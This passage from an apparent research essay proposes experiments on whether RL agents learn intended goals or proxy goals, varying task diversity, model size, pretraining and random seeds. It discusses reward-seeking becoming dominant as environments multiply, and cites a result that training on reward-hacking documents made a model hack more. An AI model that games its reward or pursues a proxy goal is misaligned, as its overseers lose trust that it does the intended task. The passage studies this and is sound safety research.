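Brown and Young predicted agents' goals without measuring complexity. They fitted their model to agents trained without distractors (unrewarded extra objects), then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained with distractors. The model did better than all the alternatives they tried. This is evidence that one can predict which goal an agent will learn, whether or not simplicity is the reason the agent learns it.

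### Varying tasks, size and pretraining separately

The most capable models tend to be larger, to have more pretraining and to be trained on more kinds of task. Comparing them with small agents can't show which of these differences affects their goals. Each difference needs a separate experiment that holds the other two fixed.

To test the effect of task diversity, researchers could train agents on a fixed number of episodes, divided among 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of task. Each kind would have its own local cue that accompanies success, and a score counter would accompany success in all of them. The researchers would then test the agents in situations where the cue, the counter and the user's request point to different actions. If the compression argument is right, agents should switch from following the local cues to following the user's request as the number of kinds of task grows. Its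 critics would expect them to switch to the counter instead, or to whatever the grader seems to reward.

*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect reward-seeking when training is most varied. Its mathematical model divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and training makes the more successful kind more common. Progress in one environment also carries over to similar ones.

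In a single environment, an agent can come to rely on reasoning about reward because that approach starts out more successful or because the agent gets better at it faster. Adding environments favors this approach further if what the agent learns about seeking reward carries over at least as well as its task-specific skills. In simulations, reward-seeking became dominant above a critical number of environments. This number was higher when the agent was less likely to reason about reward at the start, and the relation was nearly linear on logarithmic scales. A low initial probability of reward-seeking therefore offers limited protection if the agent trains in enough varied environments.

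The simulations assume, rather than show, that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average. They also assume that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, an assumption the post calls unrealistic. The post reports only simulations, but it proposes testing the theory on language models. The models would first be fine-tuned to reason about reward often enough for the effect to appear in a small experiment, then tested in single environments and later in combinations of them.

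Mallen and Shlegeris make a similar argument in words. They argue that training strengthens the more general motivation each time an agent enters a new environment where it has no suitable habit but can work out what would earn reward. They add that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one proxy for each might be enough. An experiment on diversity should therefore vary the number of reward functions as well as the number of tasks.

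The effect of model size is difficult to isolate because larger models are also better at the tasks, so a shortcut like always choosing option A in Mishra and colleagues' maths questions adds less to their reward. A fair comparison would match the difficulty of the questions to each model, so that the shortcut added the same amount of reward for all of them. The objection predicts that larger models would still be more likely to learn the intended goal, because they represent it better. If proxies are just as easy for a larger model to represent, size should make little difference.

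The questions can't be so easy that a model always gets them right, because training would then have nothing left to reinforce. Cotra's design avoids this problem by starting with a model that has the concept but doesn't yet act on it.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers could pretrain copies of one small model on nearly identical text, varying only how much of it discusses the intended goal, and then give every copy the same reinforcement. If the objection is right about pretrained models, the copies that have learned the intended concept well should adopt it as their goal, even when following a crude cue earns as much reward. If reinforcement mostly favors the strongest cue in the task, the change in text should have little effect on which goal the copies learn.

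There is some evidence that a model's starting point affects what it learns. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary result in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) uses a simple simulation to show how the strategies a model tries first can determine which solution it learns. If two strategies earn the same reward and the model tries one twice as often, training will reinforce that one twice as often. A related approach is to give the model the relevant concept during reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention 2023 work by Starace, who investigated whether describing the task to an agent in ordinary language would push its inductive bias toward the correct goal.

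### Many seeds in ordinary environments

None of these experiments would show how often proxy goals arise in ordinary training, because that requires a sample of environments that nobody chose for their ability to mislead. Researchers could, for instance, train agents on every game in an existing collection without modifying the games. Before training, a separate group would list the plausible proxies in each game and build test levels that separate them from the intended goal. The researchers would separately count agents that merely became incompetent in the test levels.

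If inductive biases generally work against proxies, competent pursuit of one should be rare in such a sample, even in games where training barely distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. It should be common in those games if reinforcement routinely produces proxies. The count of such cases would probably be too low, because a test can find only the proxies that somebody thought to list.

Each game needs many random seeds. If 1 percent of training runs produce a proxy goal, it takes 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Repeated runs of each game would also help to separate bias from chance, which a single run per game can't do. Suppose half of all agents learn a proxy. If the agents divide evenly within every game, which goal an agent learns is probably a matter of chance. If all the agents in half of the games learn the proxy and none in the other half do, the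 bias is strong but its direction depends on the game.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents with different seeds, but on only a few goals, in mazes they had simplified to study a known failure. Brown and Young covered their whole grid of colours and shapes, but with one seed per agent. Their code and data are public, and training 100 agents on each of their 12 basic objects would take 1,200 runs, not many more than Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. The results would show how much chance affects which feature an agent pursues, but not how often proxies arise in games designed for other purposes.
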